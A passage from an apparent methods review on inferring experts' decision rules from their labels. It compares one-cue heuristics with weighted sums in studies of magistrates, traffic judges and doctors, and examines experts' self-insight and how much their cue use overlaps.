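The paper concludes that people combine heuristics instead of using a weighted sum, contrary to the original study. But averaging the scores that the two heuristics, counting and take-the-best, give an option produces a weighted sum. Counting gives each of the four reviewers a weight of 1, and the paper represents take-the-best by weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An equal blend has weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The search found better weights for these participants, but it's impossible to tell from their choices whether they were blending the two heuristics or weighing the reviews.

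*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process. A language model repeatedly revised a rule after seeing the choices the rule failed to predict, and five rounds were enough to match Centaur. Many of the final rules gave extra weight to the most reliable reviewer, which puts them between take-the-best and an ordinary weighted sum. The researchers fitted the rules to each participant separately, so this pattern isn't just the result of averaging people who use different rules.

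The comparison with take-the-best is unfair in one respect, because the version that lost was a steep weighted sum rather than a rule that stops at the first difference. Both papers turn the weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 into probabilities, so the model predicts an almost random choice when the difference between two products is small. Suppose a person would choose correctly 98% of the time when the top reviewer favours one product and the others don't distinguish between them. If the other three reviewers all favour the other product, the difference falls from 1 to 0.125, and the model predicts only about 62%. Someone who uses take-the-best would never consider the other three, and would choose correctly 98% of the time in both situations.

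Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, went further and let language models design the experiments as well. Their system, AutoCog, chose cases on which two rules disagreed, recruited participants online, and replaced or revised the worse rule. After ten experiments with 250 people, its best rule raised each validity to a power:

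$$w_i = v_i^{\gamma}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of cue $i$, $v_i$ is its validity, and $\gamma$ differs between people. If $\gamma$ is 0, all weights are equal and the person is counting cues. If $\gamma$ is 1, the weights are the validities. With validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a $\gamma$ of 5 gives weights of 0.590, 0.328, 0.168 and 0.078. Each weight is then larger than the sum of those after it, so the choices always match take-the-best.

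This rule predicted the share of people choosing each product in Hilbig and Moshagen's data better than take-the-best, counting or an ordinary weighted sum did. But because those shares combine everyone's choices, a group in which some people count and others use take-the-best could produce the same shares as one in which everybody has a moderate $\gamma$.

For research on experts, $\gamma$ itself may be the more useful result. It estimates how strongly the top cues dominate instead of assigning an expert to one of three categories, which is closer to what researchers can infer from choices. An expert with a high $\gamma$ might still be adding up every cue.

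Jagadish and colleagues also simulated answers using known rules and tested whether AutoCog could recover those rules. It recovered take-the-best, counting and a weighted sum, though less well as they replaced more answers with coin tosses. A single-cue rule was among the hardest to find, and AutoCog needed 20 rounds instead of five to produce rules that behaved similarly. If an automatic search finds no one-cue experts, that is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

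A wider search also finds more rules that fit equally well. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied people's wrong answers to puzzles about how a coloured grid changes. A language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle, and the researchers kept the edited programs that reproduced a person's wrong answer exactly. They found at least one such program for about half of the wrong answers, and typically two different ones for each answer they could reproduce. A yes/no label contains much less information than a whole grid, so an analyst who uses software to search for the rule behind 40 labels should expect several good candidates, and will need new cases that those candidates classify differently.

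## Why studies of courts and doctors disagree about one-cue decisions

Some researchers have concluded that magistrates and doctors often base decisions on a single cue, while others using similar methods found no reason to prefer that explanation. Most of these studies compare the matching heuristic, a rule for classifying individual cases, with a weighted sum of the cues. Which model does better depends heavily on how researchers set them up and on what information the case files contain.

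### How the matching heuristic works

Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, needed a rule for bail decisions, and take-the-best only chooses between two options. English magistrates can release a defendant unconditionally, attach conditions such as a curfew, or keep the defendant in custody. Dhami treated the last two as a single "punitive" label. To fit the heuristic to one magistrate's decisions, the analyst does the following:

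1. Choose a warning value for each cue. This is the value that occurs most often among the cases the magistrate labelled punitively. If 14 of 18 men and three of nine women received punitive decisions, the warning value for gender is "male".
2. Rank the cues by the share of cases with the warning value that the magistrate labelled punitively. For gender this is 14/18, or 0.78. Dhami calls this share the cue's utilisation validity. It describes the magistrate's decisions, whereas cue validity describes what defendants actually go on to do.
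3. Choose $k$, the maximum number of cues to search. The analyst tries every number from one upwards and keeps the one that predicts the most decisions correctly, or the smallest if there is a tie.
4. Set the default. If none of the top $k$ cues has its warning value, the heuristic predicts unconditional bail.

The heuristic then checks a new case's cues in rank order and predicts a punitive decision at the first warning value. It is a fast-and-frugal tree in which every early exit leads to the same prediction.

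Because all the early exits lead to the same label, the order of the top $k$ cues makes no difference to the prediction. Let $x_i$ be 1 if a case has the warning value on cue $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The heuristic predicts a punitive decision whenever

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_k \ge 1$$

A magistrate who reads all $k$ cues and acts if any of them is worrying will make the same decisions as one who follows the heuristic and stops at the first worrying cue. A linear model can also reproduce the heuristic exactly, by giving one point for each warning value and setting the threshold at one, although Dhami argues that no linear model can do so when $k$ is greater than one. When $k$ is one, there is no search order to test. A magistrate's decisions can suggest which cues matter, but they can't show that a single cue decided a case.

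The heuristic can also leave out a cue that an expert needs. For example, the officer may label a firm risky only if it both made a loss and owes more than it owns. If the four combinations of these signs are equally common, the heuristic classifies three of them correctly with $k = 1$ but only two with $k = 2$, so the analyst would report that the officer uses one cue.

### Magistrates judging invented defendants

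Dhami and Peter Ayton published the first test of the heuristic in 2001, and Dhami's thesis describes it in detail. In a postal survey, 81 magistrates judged 41 invented defendants, each described by nine cues, including the seriousness of the offence, previous convictions and the prosecution's request. Dhami fitted models to each magistrate's decisions on 27 of the cases and tested them on seven others. The remaining seven cases were repeats.

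The two alternatives to the heuristic were a weighted sum and a simple count of the cues that pointed towards a punitive decision. Each predicted a punitive decision if a case's total was at least the average total.

| Model | Correct on the 27 fitted cases | Correct on the seven new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Matching heuristic | 74.0% | 65.6% |
| Weighted sum | 73.6% | 59.3% |
| Count | 69.4% | 63.0% |

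The best value of $k$ was one for 75% of the magistrates, two for 21% and three for the rest. Dhami concluded that the heuristic described the magistrates best and that most of them used one cue. The heuristic again did best in another study in the thesis, which also used invented cases.

The lead on new cases is only 6.3 percentage points, which is less than half a case when each magistrate has seven. An overall test found no significant difference between the three models on new cases, although a direct one-sided comparison between the heuristic and the weighted sum found one. All the magistrates saw the same seven defendants, so one or two unusual cases could have produced the gap. For 57 of the 81 magistrates, the result for the best model changed between the fitted cases and the new ones.

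The heuristic's lead also depends on the mix of decisions. On new cases it correctly predicted 72% of punitive decisions but only 51% of unconditional releases, while the count predicted 56% and 89%. At these rates, the count would have led by 72% to 61% if the magistrates had made equal numbers of the two decisions. Dhami points out that a rule that acts on any one warning sign tends to predict too many punitive decisions.

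Dhami compares the models with a chance level of 50%, but some magistrates were much stricter than others. The number of unconditional releases per magistrate in the 27 fitted cases ranged from 2 to 23, with a standard deviation of 4.9. If these numbers were roughly normally distributed, always predicting each magistrate's more common decision would have been right about 65% of the time. The heuristic's 74% accuracy would then be about nine points above this baseline, compared with 24 points above chance.

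### Bail hearings in two London courts

The heuristic had a much clearer lead in real hearings. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, modelled 342 bail decisions in two London courts. On new cases, the heuristic predicted 91.8% of decisions in one court and 85.4% in the other, compared with 86.3% and 73.4% for a weighted sum of 25 cues. The thesis gives a lower figure for the weighted sum in the first court, 80.4%.

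These results are also far above what an analyst could achieve without looking at the cues, by always predicting each court's more common decision. The figures in the thesis imply that this would have been right 61% of the time for the first court (unconditional release) and 56% of the time for the second (a punitive decision).

The most useful cues were mostly earlier decisions by other people, and Dhami accused the courts of "passing the buck". In the thesis's example model for the first court, the first cue is whether the prosecution requested conditions or opposed bail, the second is whether the previous bench had imposed conditions or custody, and the third is whether the police had. In the example for the second court, the first cue is previous convictions for a similar offence, followed by the decisions of the police and the previous bench.

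Magistrates might agree with a prosecutor because both have drawn the same conclusion from the same facts. Dhami replies that the earlier decisions weren't significantly related to the characteristics of the cases. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a relationship can exist without being significant, and prosecutors may have known things that the observers didn't record. A good deal of information was also missing, including the police's decision in 101 of the 159 hearings in the first court and 136 of the 183 in the second.

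Even if magistrates simply followed the prosecutor's request, the prosecutor may have weighed many cues before making it. A one-cue model of the court would then be correct, but the defendant's outcome would still depend on all of those cues.

The 2003 models describe whole courts rather than individual magistrates. The hearings involved 58 benches drawn from 111 magistrates, and Dhami fitted one model to all the benches in a court. Some magistrates may have followed the prosecution while others weighed the whole case and usually reached the same conclusion as the prosecution. A bench could also settle on a simple rule that none of its members would use alone. In *On getting inside the judge's mind*, Dhami and Belton (2017) acknowledge that analysing many judges together may be the wrong way to identify how any one of them thinks. They recommend using psychologically plausible models to study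 decisions on realistic cases.

The heuristic's accuracy was also less stable than the averages suggest. Dhami divided each court's hearings in half at random ten times, fitting the models on one half and testing them on the other. The heuristic predicted the new cases best in seven of the ten divisions. For the second court, the thesis reports that the heuristic's accuracy had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Nine results of about 92% and one of about 35% would produce both that figure and the reported average. A model that relies on two or three cues can fail badly if the wrong ones happen to work best in the fitting cases.

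### Whether the weighted sum was a fair rival

Bröder (2002), in *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, applied the 2001 procedure to simulated data and found that it led to invalid conclusions. One of his objections was that the number of cues could vary in the heuristic, while the weighted sum had to use them all. Testing on new cases reduces this advantage, because a model fitted too closely to one set of cases usually does worse on another. But such testing doesn't correct for a badly designed rival model.

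Ines, the loan officer who adds up points, shows how this can happen. If an analyst applies the same procedure to her labels for all 64 possible firms, the results are as follows:

| Model of Ines's labels | Firms labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Matching heuristic with $k = 2$ | 53 |
| Weighted sum with the average as its threshold | 53 |
| Weighted sum with the same weights and the best threshold | 61 |
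| Ines's own points and threshold | 64 |

Ines weighs all six cues. The heuristic checks for a missed payment, then for a loss, and uses 1.5 cues on average. It performs as well as the weighted sum, so an analyst who prefers the simpler of two equally good models would wrongly conclude that she never looks at more than two.

The weighted sum does badly partly because of how the procedure chooses its weights. For each sign, it compares how often the expert applies the label when the sign is present with how often she applies it when the sign is absent, and uses the larger share as the weight. Ines calls 43 of the 64 firms risky, so even a sign she ignored would get a weight of 0.67. A missed payment gets 0.91 and a change of accountant gets 0.72, although she gives the missed payment four times as many points. The threshold causes more of the errors. Setting it at the average makes the model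 classify exactly half of the firms as risky, which is too few, and moving it corrects eight of the 11 mistakes.

The weighted sum may have had another handicap in the bail studies. As the thesis describes it, every cue has a positive weight, and in the worked example male defendants are coded as 0. For a magistrate who was harsher on men, the sum would then add points for women. If the software worked as described, the weighted sum would sometimes have used cues in the wrong direction, and the heuristic could have beaten it without describing the magistrates well.

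### Traffic judges

Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, tried to make the comparison fairer. They coded 639 closed cases from two judges in an Israeli town, 351 from Judge A and 288 from Judge B. They used 11 cues, including the seriousness of the offence, previous offences and whether the defendant came to court. Sentences could combine a fine, a licence suspension and prison, so they weighted the three equally in a severity index and split the sentences at the median into "punitive" and "nonpunitive".

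Leiser and Schatzberg also found a problem with how the heuristic chooses its warning values. Suppose a judge gives severe sentences to 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women. The 2003 method makes "male" the warning value because 300 is more than 90, even though the judge punishes a larger share of women severely (90% versus 75%). Leiser and Schatzberg compared this method with one that chooses the value with the higher share of severe sentences.

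| How the warning value is chosen | Correct on new cases | Average maximum number of cues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number of severe sentences | 57% | 1.2 |
| Highest share of severe sentences | 61% | 2.6 to 3.3 |

The analyst's choice of method more than doubled the number of cues the judges appeared to use. The original method favours common values, such as being male, so the heuristic usually stops after checking only a few cues. Its low cue counts may partly reflect how common those values are in the files.

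Leiser and Schatzberg then improved the weighted sum by letting the number of cues vary. They also tried weighting each cue by how much the share of severe sentences differed between its two values. With this weighting, the sum did significantly better than the original version of the heuristic. When each model had its best settings, the weighted sum was slightly but not significantly ahead, so the study did not reproduce the heuristic's advantage.

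The weighted sum didn't predict new cases any better when its number of cues could vary, which suggests that the extra freedom Bröder objected to was not the main problem, at least with these data. But Leiser and Schatzberg kept the average as the threshold, so their weighted sum may still have performed worse than it could have.

The researchers thought it remarkable that the heuristic did nearly as well as the weighted sum with far fewer cues. In the final comparison, the heuristic used an average of 1.7 cues or fewer, while the weighted sum used between six and nine. The 1.7 is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.3 in an earlier set of simulations of what seems to be the same version of the heuristic. The heuristic also counted some combinations of two facts as one cue. For example, it used a single cue for defendants who were Arab and didn't come to court, 89% of whom received severe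 sentences from Judge A.

Both models predicted only about 60% of sentences correctly, compared with 51% for always predicting the more common label. For Judge B, no warning value had a utilisation validity above 0.57, so neither model could predict much from any single cue. The index of severity probably reduced accuracy further. The researchers asked four traffic lawyers to rate the severity of 54 punishments, hoping to use their average ratings to weight the three parts, but the lawyers disagreed too much for the averages to be useful.

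Errors in the index would make any difference between the models look smaller. If it put a quarter of the sentences on the wrong side of the median at random, a model that was right about the judge's intended severity 80% of the time would score 65%, and one that was right 70% of the time would score 60%, halving the difference. The tie between the two models is therefore weak evidence that they describe traffic judges equally well, but better evidence that the heuristic's lead in the bail studies can't be assumed to hold elsewhere.

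The bail files also recorded what the prosecutor, the police and the previous bench wanted or had decided, and the traffic researchers had no equivalent for this. A cue like this can predict most decisions on its own. The gap between 92% in one study and 60% in the other may be due more to the information in the files than to how magistrates and traffic judges think.

### Doctors prescribing and diagnosing

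Dhami and Clare Harries tested the heuristic against a stronger alternative, logistic regression. They asked 36 English doctors whether they would prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 invented patients described by 12 cues. Thirty of the patients were repeats, so they fitted the models to the other 100. Dhami reports in the thesis that the heuristic matched 74.1% of the doctors' decisions on those 100 patients on average, and regression 74.0%. Because the models were tested on the same cases they were fitted to, these figures don't measure how well either would predict decisions about new patients.

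The heuristic used significantly fewer cues than regression, but the study counted cues differently for the two models. For regression it counted only the statistically significant cues, and for the heuristic it counted the cues that gave the best fit. The difference may therefore come from the counting methods. The two models were almost equally accurate, so their accuracy gives no reason to think the heuristic's lower count is correct.

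*Improving Fast and Frugal Modeling in Relation to Regression Analysis* (Backlund, Bring and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed data on the same kind of prescribing decision and on diagnosing heart failure. It added an extended heuristic that accounts for how common each cue value is. In the prescribing task, the original heuristic often used the most important cues in the opposite direction to treatment guidelines, while the extended heuristic and regression did not.

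The original method of choosing a warning value could easily have caused this. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have diabetes, and a doctor prescribes the drug for 16 of them and for 32 of the other 80. The original method would make "no diabetes" the warning value because 32 is more than 16, even though the doctor prescribes for 80% of patients with diabetes and only 40% of those without. Taken literally, the model would wrongly describe the doctor as applying the guidelines backwards.

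The extended heuristic fitted the prescribing decisions significantly better than the original, though regression fitted slightly better still. In the diagnosis task, both versions of the heuristic used fewer cues than regression. In the prescribing task, regression used more or fewer cues than the heuristics, depending on the significance level. Backlund and colleagues' evidence that doctors rely on a few cues is therefore stronger for diagnosis than for prescribing.

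According to Leiser and Schatzberg, a later study by Smith and Gilhooly (2006) found that the heuristic modelled treatment decisions for depression better than regression did. Studies in both law and medicine have produced results for and against the heuristic, so the disagreement is not simply between the two fields.

### How to make a fair comparison

The problems in these studies suggest some rules for anyone comparing a one-cue or lexicographic model with a weighted sum:

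- Fit the models to one person at a time. If there are too few cases for that, describe the result as a model of the group.
- Give the models similar freedom. If the heuristic can choose how many cues to use, the weighted sum should be able to choose its cues, weights and threshold. Regression with a penalty on large weights is a better rival than a sum with improvised weights.
- Check the direction of every cue. A warning value should be one that makes the label more likely for that expert, not just one that is common in the files.
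- Make all the choices using the fitting cases only. This includes how to treat missing information and which cues to combine. In the thesis, Dhami tried two ways of handling missing information and chose one for the second court partly by its results on the test cases, though this made a difference of only about one point. Leiser and Schatzberg looked for useful combinations of cues in all of the data before dividing it.
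- Keep enough cases for testing. Suppose two models disagree on a fifth of new cases and one of them is right in 60% of those disagreements, giving it a four-point lead. It would take about 500 cases for that lead to reach two standard errors. Snook, Dhami and Kavanagh (2011), in *Simply criminal*, compared the heuristic with a weighted sum using 40 burglars who each judged whether 20 photographed homes were occupied, which is far too few to identify one burglar's rule in this way. Using diagnostic cases would reduce the number needed.
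- Report what very simple predictions achieve, such as always choosing the expert's most common label or, in a bail court, always doing what the prosecutor asked. Repeat agreement shows how much room there is for improvement at the other end.
- Count cues in the same way for each model, for example by how much the accuracy on new cases falls without each cue.
- Try the whole procedure on simulated experts whose rules are known, as Bröder did. The simulated experts should include some who weigh many cues, some who use one, and some who act only when two warning signs occur together, all with realistic rates of error. If the procedure reports that someone like Ines uses two cues, the analyst should fix it before applying it to real people.

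## Checking experts' own accounts against their labels

Labels often fit several rules, so it makes sense to ask the expert which cues mattered. Researchers call the match between a person's account and the cue weights estimated from their judgements "self-insight", and most have found it to be moderate. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes this as comparing two models, one inferred statistically from the judgements and one that the person describes. Either model could be wrong, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the expert lacks insight.

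### Ways of asking

Analysts have mostly used four methods:

- The expert names the cues that mattered after each case, as the human-resources consultants did.
- The expert spreads 100 points over the cues at the end. If Ines, the invented loan officer who adds up points, knew her own rule, she would give about 29 to a missed payment and 7 to a change of accountant.
- The expert rates the importance of each cue, for example from 0 to 10. A high rating for one cue takes nothing away from the others, so it is easy to rate many cues highly.
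- The expert sees charts of several people's estimated weights and tries to pick out their own.

Analysts usually correlate the weights experts state with those estimated by regression. They can also predict an expert's judgements from the stated weights and see how much less accurate the predictions are than those from regression. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries's 1995 doctoral thesis on doctors' self-insight, summarises a 1975 study in which Cook and Stewart tried seven ways of getting weights from people, including points, ratings and comparing cues two at a time. With three cues, the stated weights explained 72 to 76% of the variance in people's judgements, and regression explained 79 to 83%. In a different task with seven cues, the stated weights explained 49 to 58% and regression explained 67 to 76%. None of the seven methods was clearly the best.

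The timing and wording of the question may matter more. Reilly and Doherty found that people's ratings depended on whether they gave them before or after judging the cases. An expert also needs to know what range of values the question covers. Cholesterol may determine many decisions if patients' levels vary widely, but few if the levels are similar.

### What general practitioners said and did

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, asked 35 family doctors near Plymouth how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug to each of 130 imaginary patients. Thirteen nearly uncorrelated cues described each patient. Afterwards, an interviewer read out the two ends of each cue's range and asked which would make the doctor more likely to prescribe. The doctor then rated from 0 to 10 how much the cue had affected the decisions.

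| Cue | Said it affected them (of 34 doctors) | Significant weight (of 33 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 22 |
| Smoking | 30 | 14 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |
| Occupation | 10 | 3 |

When a doctor said that a cue had not mattered, its estimated weight was usually close to zero, but cues that the doctor said had mattered could have large or negligible weights. On average, four cues had significant weights, while doctors rated between six and seven cues above five.

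Harries reports the same pattern when the doctors judged whether to prescribe preventive drugs for migraine and, in a smaller group, hormone replacement therapy. The average correlation between stated and estimated weights was between 0.66 and 0.69 for all three treatments. The doctors' stated weights predicted their judgements much less well than regression did:

| Treatment | Variance explained by stated weights | By regression, same patients | By regression, new patients (estimate) |
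|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol-lowering drug | 21% | 42% | 28% |
| Migraine prevention | 36% | 64% | 55% |
| Hormone replacement therapy | 27% | 47% | 34% |

The comparison on the same patients is unfair to the doctors, because the regression weights were fitted to those same judgements. A regression on 13 cues would explain about 10% of the variance in even 130 random judgements. The last column shows the results after a standard correction for this (Stein's formula). The correction removes most of the gap for the cholesterol-lowering drug, but the gap for migraine remains large.

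Harries also compared the sizes of the weights. This required putting each doctor's ratings, $r_i$, on the same scale as the regression weights. For uncorrelated cues, the rescaled weight is

$$w_i = \frac{r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j r_j^2}}$$

After rescaling, doctors' stated weights were larger than the estimated ones for nearly every cue, which Harries took as a sign that doctors overrated the cues. But the rescaling is accurate only if the cues explain all the variance in a doctor's judgements, and they explained 42% for the cholesterol-lowering drug. Doctors with perfect insight but the same inconsistency would have had stated weights about 1.5 times too large ($1/\sqrt{0.42}$). Correlations between the stated and estimated weights do not have this problem.

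### Recognising one's own policy

People might know their policies without being able to put them into numbers. Reilly and Doherty tested this by asking students to pick out their own estimated weights from among those of other students. In their 1989 study, the students' ratings had an average correlation of 0.20 with their estimated weights, yet seven of 11 students identified their own policy. In their 1992 study, 35 of 77 students did so. Both results were much better than chance.

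Beckstead objects that Reilly and Doherty presented the policies in a way that made them easier to recognise. They replaced every weight that was not significant at the 1% level with zero, and most of the students said they had used the zeros to find their policy. Since significance depends on a person's consistency as well as on the weight, a zero did not mean the same thing for every student, and a different significance level would have produced a different pattern of zeros.

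The objection weakens the evidence that the students knew their weights, but some evidence of insight remains. The zeros could help only students who had some idea of which cues had little effect on their judgements. That knowledge is useful, and the doctors showed something close to it when they correctly said that a cue had not mattered.

Harries, Evans and Dennis (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, repeated the test with 32 of the Plymouth doctors about ten months after the original task. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts and could choose three, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. According to the thesis, 17 of 30 doctors found their estimated policy for the cholesterol-lowering drug, and 18 of 30 found the one they had stated. For migraine, 12 of 30 found their estimated policy and 12 of 30 found their stated one. Beckstead notes that darker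 bars marked the significant weights in these charts, which may have helped the doctors in the same way as the zeros.

A doctor can pass this test by knowing only one thing about his or her policy. Eleven of the 33 doctors, for example, were significantly less likely to prescribe to smokers. One who remembered only that, and could see it in the charts, could narrow the 12 charts to four or five and would find the right one within three choices about 70% of the time. The test is harder when doctors have similar policies. They agreed more about migraine, which may be why fewer of them recognised their policies for it. Recognition is therefore better evidence that people know what is unusual about their policy than that they know all of its weights.

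### Why experts name cues that show no weight

#### Weak statistical tests

Ines uses all six warning signs, but only four were significant in a regression on her labels. If she said she used six, researchers who counted only the significant ones would wrongly conclude that she had overstated how many she used.

The doctors' judgements about the cholesterol-lowering drug were noisy, with the 13 cues explaining 42% of the variance. With 130 patients, a cue's standardised weight had to be about 0.14 to be significant. If an expert gives yes/no labels and says yes half the time, a yes/no cue would have to determine about one decision in seven to reach that weight. A cue that determined one in ten would usually not be significant.

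The averages suggest that many doctors gave family history a little weight. Only seven had a significant weight for it, but the average across all 33 was 0.06, more than three standard errors from zero. This evidence isn't conclusive, because all the doctors judged the same patients, and any peculiarity in that set would have affected all their weights. Occupation, which most doctors said they ignored, also had an average weight nearly three standard errors from zero.

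Weak tests don't explain why the doctors rated the minor cues so highly. On average, they rated family history 6.2 and cholesterol 8.7, but the average estimated weight for family history was about a sixth of that for cholesterol. The migraine results are stronger evidence of overrating, because the doctors were more consistent and the estimated weights were more precise. Doctors rated the length of attacks 6.8 and their frequency 9.2 on average, but the estimated weights were 0.10 and 0.67.

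Some of the mismatch between the ratings and the estimated weights may come from how people use a rating scale, since the instructions didn't specify that a cue rated 8 should have twice the effect of a cue rated 4. Comparing only the order of the cues avoids this problem, but the average rank correlation was still only 0.59 for the cholesterol-lowering drug and 0.64 for migraine. Errors in the estimated weights would also lower these correlations, because several cues had weights near zero and chance could easily change their order.

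#### Poor insight

To say how much a cue mattered over 130 patients, a doctor has to estimate something like a correlation from memory. Harries describes research showing that people are bad at this even with simple data and often don't notice correlations of 0.2 or 0.4. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that when people can't observe the causes of their own behaviour, they give the explanation that seems most plausible. A doctor who knows that family history raises the risk of heart disease may assume that it affected their decisions.

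Experts may instead be reporting which cues they looked at. To test this, Harries, Evans and Dennis had 30 of the doctors judge 100 of the same patients again, this time with the 13 cues hidden until the doctors chose to reveal them. According to the thesis, the doctors looked at a median of 6.4 cues per patient, compared with an average of about four significant cues. For the 19 doctors whose policies had stayed fairly stable, the earlier ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 with how often they looked at each cue, but only 0.46 with the cue's new estimated weight.

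This fits the idea that doctors remember where they looked but not how much it changed their judgement. But an analyst can count looks at a cue almost without error, while estimated weights are noisy, which lowers their correlation with anything else. Doctors may also look at and rate highly the cues they were taught to consider, so their ratings might not come from remembering where they looked.

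#### Cues that matter only in rare cases

An expert may be right that a cue matters even if it seldom affects a decision. Suppose a loan officer labels every firm risky if its owner has been convicted of fraud, and labels half of all other firms risky. The officer could reasonably rate a fraud conviction ten out of ten for importance. But if 2% of owners have one, convictions explain only about 2% of the variance in the officer's labels, and a set of 50 firms would include about one convicted owner.

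This problem was smaller for the Plymouth patients, because the researchers varied the cues on purpose. But a cue could still matter only in combination with others. Harries gives the example of a doctor who considers the patient's wishes only if there is a medical case for the drug. When doctors had to reveal the facts themselves, 20 of the 30 looked at significantly more facts for patients they were more likely to treat. Perhaps they stopped as soon as they found a reason not to prescribe, in which case the later cues would affect fewer decisions.

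Harries tested this explanation and rejected it. If it were right, one might expect the doctors who varied most in how many facts they looked at to have the largest mismatch between ratings and weights, but they didn't. This is a weak test because it included only 30 doctors, and Harries acknowledges that someone can look at the same facts every time and still use them only in certain combinations. Rare or conditional use may therefore explain some individual mismatches, but it is less likely to explain a pattern that appeared across so many cues and three different treatments.

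### How the question changed the burglars' answers

Snook and colleagues asked burglars to judge whether photographed homes were occupied. For each home, the burglars described in their own words what had influenced them. At the end, they rated how important eight cues had been across all 20 decisions. The descriptions matched the cue use estimated from their decisions better than the ratings did. Most burglars correctly identified the most important cue in the model of their own decisions, which was generally whether there was a vehicle outside.

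Describing one decision immediately after making it requires less memory than summarising 20, and an open question doesn't remind people of cues they had not thought about. This makes the result plausible, but comparing accounts with the models may have biased it towards the descriptions. Snook and colleagues found that the matching heuristic, which can use very few cues, predicted the decisions best. A burglar who mentions only the car will match a one-cue model better than one who gives some importance to all eight cues, even if the second burglar's account is more accurate. Having to explain each decision may also have changed how the burglars decided.

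### What to infer from a match or a mismatch

If an expert names a cue and its estimated weight is clearly above the level the analyst considers negligible, the analyst can reasonably conclude that the expert uses it. The labels are a better guide than the expert's ratings to how much the cue matters. A match is stronger evidence of self-insight when the cue is unusual. Any doctor would guess that cholesterol affects the prescription of a cholesterol-lowering drug, so a match on that cue is weak evidence. A match also doesn't show which rule the expert follows. Ruth, unlike Ines, stops at the first sign that settles the case, but both could truthfully name a missed payment as their most important sign.

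If the expert names a cue that shows no weight in the model, the analyst should first check the confidence interval for that weight. A wide interval means there isn't enough evidence to contradict the expert. If the interval is narrow and close to zero, the analyst can ask the expert for a case in which the cue would change the label, then construct several pairs of similar cases that differ only in that cue. If the expert's labels differ within these pairs more often than they do when the same case is repeated, the expert was right and the model is missing a condition. If they don't, the expert probably looks at the cue without giving it much weight.

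If a cue helps predict an expert's labels even though the expert says it doesn't matter, it may be standing in for another cue. For example, a firm's age might stand in for its dependence on one customer. The analyst can test this too by having the expert label pairs of cases that differ only in age. If age still changes the labels, the analyst should trust the labels over the expert's account, because people can be unaware of an influence or unwilling to admit it.

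The analyst can usually leave out a cue if the expert says it doesn't matter and its estimated weight is near zero, at least for cases like those in the exercise. The Plymouth doctors' accounts of their own judgments were most reliable for the cues they said they had ignored.

Experts can also explain reasons that no set of weights would reveal. Some doctors who were less likely to treat smokers told Evans and colleagues that smoking was so dangerous that lowering cholesterol would achieve little. Others withheld the drug to persuade patients to quit. Both groups might give smoking the same weight, but a patient's promise to quit could change only the second group's decision.

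## Measuring overlap and disagreement between experts

How often two experts agree on labels doesn't show whether they use the same cues. An analyst measuring how much experts differ therefore has to compare the cues they use, the weights they give those cues and the labels they assign.

### Comparing cues, weights and labels

The simplest measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of cues both experts use divided by the number that at least one of them uses. It is 0 if they share no cues and 1 if they use the same ones.

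For weights, the analyst can correlate the two experts' estimated weights across the cues. For labels, the obvious measure is the share of cases the experts label alike, but some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Here $A$ is the share of cases with matching labels, and $C$ is the share expected if both experts assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. The three invented loan officers compare as follows across all 64 possible firms:

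| Officers | Cue overlap | Correlation of regression weights | Firms labelled alike | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and Karl | 6/6 | undefined | 57 | 0.75 |
| Ines and Ruth | 3/6 | 0.84 | 55 | 0.69 |
| Karl and Ruth | 3/6 | undefined | 48 | 0.46 |

Ruth shares as many cues with Karl as with Ines, but she agrees with Ines much more often because Ines gives the most weight to the three cues Ruth checks. Karl weights all his cues equally, so his weights don't correlate with anyone's.

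Disagreement also depends on how strict each expert is. An officer who used Ines's point system but called a firm risky only at eight points, instead of six, would disagree with her about 15 of the 64 firms. Ruth uses half as many cues as Ines and a different kind of rule, yet disagrees with her about only nine.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose two experts each pick three of 11 cues at random. Of the 165 sets the second expert could pick, 56 contain none of the first expert's cues, so the two share at least one cue 66% of the time. Their average overlap is 0.18. Among ten such experts, about 30 of the 45 pairs would share a cue. So if experts use "different but overlapping" cues, as the human-resources consultants seemed to, that is no evidence that they think alike.

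The baseline rises with the number of cues each expert uses. Two experts who each pick six of 11 must share at least one, and their average overlap is 0.39. The baseline also rises if one cue is an obvious choice. If every doctor picks cholesterol, plus two of the other ten cues at random, the average overlap is 0.32. An analyst can allow for both effects by shuffling the data many times, keeping the number of cues each expert uses and the number of experts who use each cue. Pairs of experts that overlap more than they do in the shuffled data may belong to a group with a similar policy.

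Errors in the cue sets usually lower the measured overlap. Suppose two experts have an identical policy that uses six cues, each with a 42% chance of reaching significance. An analyst who counts only significant cues will find an average overlap of about 0.27, although the true figure is 1.

### How redundancy makes different experts agree

Suppose two experts each rate cases by adding up three cues, and have no cues in common. If every cue has a variance of 1 and any two cues correlate at $\rho$, each sum has a variance of $3 + 6\rho$, and the covariance between the sums is $9\rho$. The correlation between the experts is then

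$$r = \frac{9\rho}{3+6\rho} = \frac{3\rho}{1+2\rho}$$

| Correlation between cues | Correlation between the experts | Cases labelled alike |
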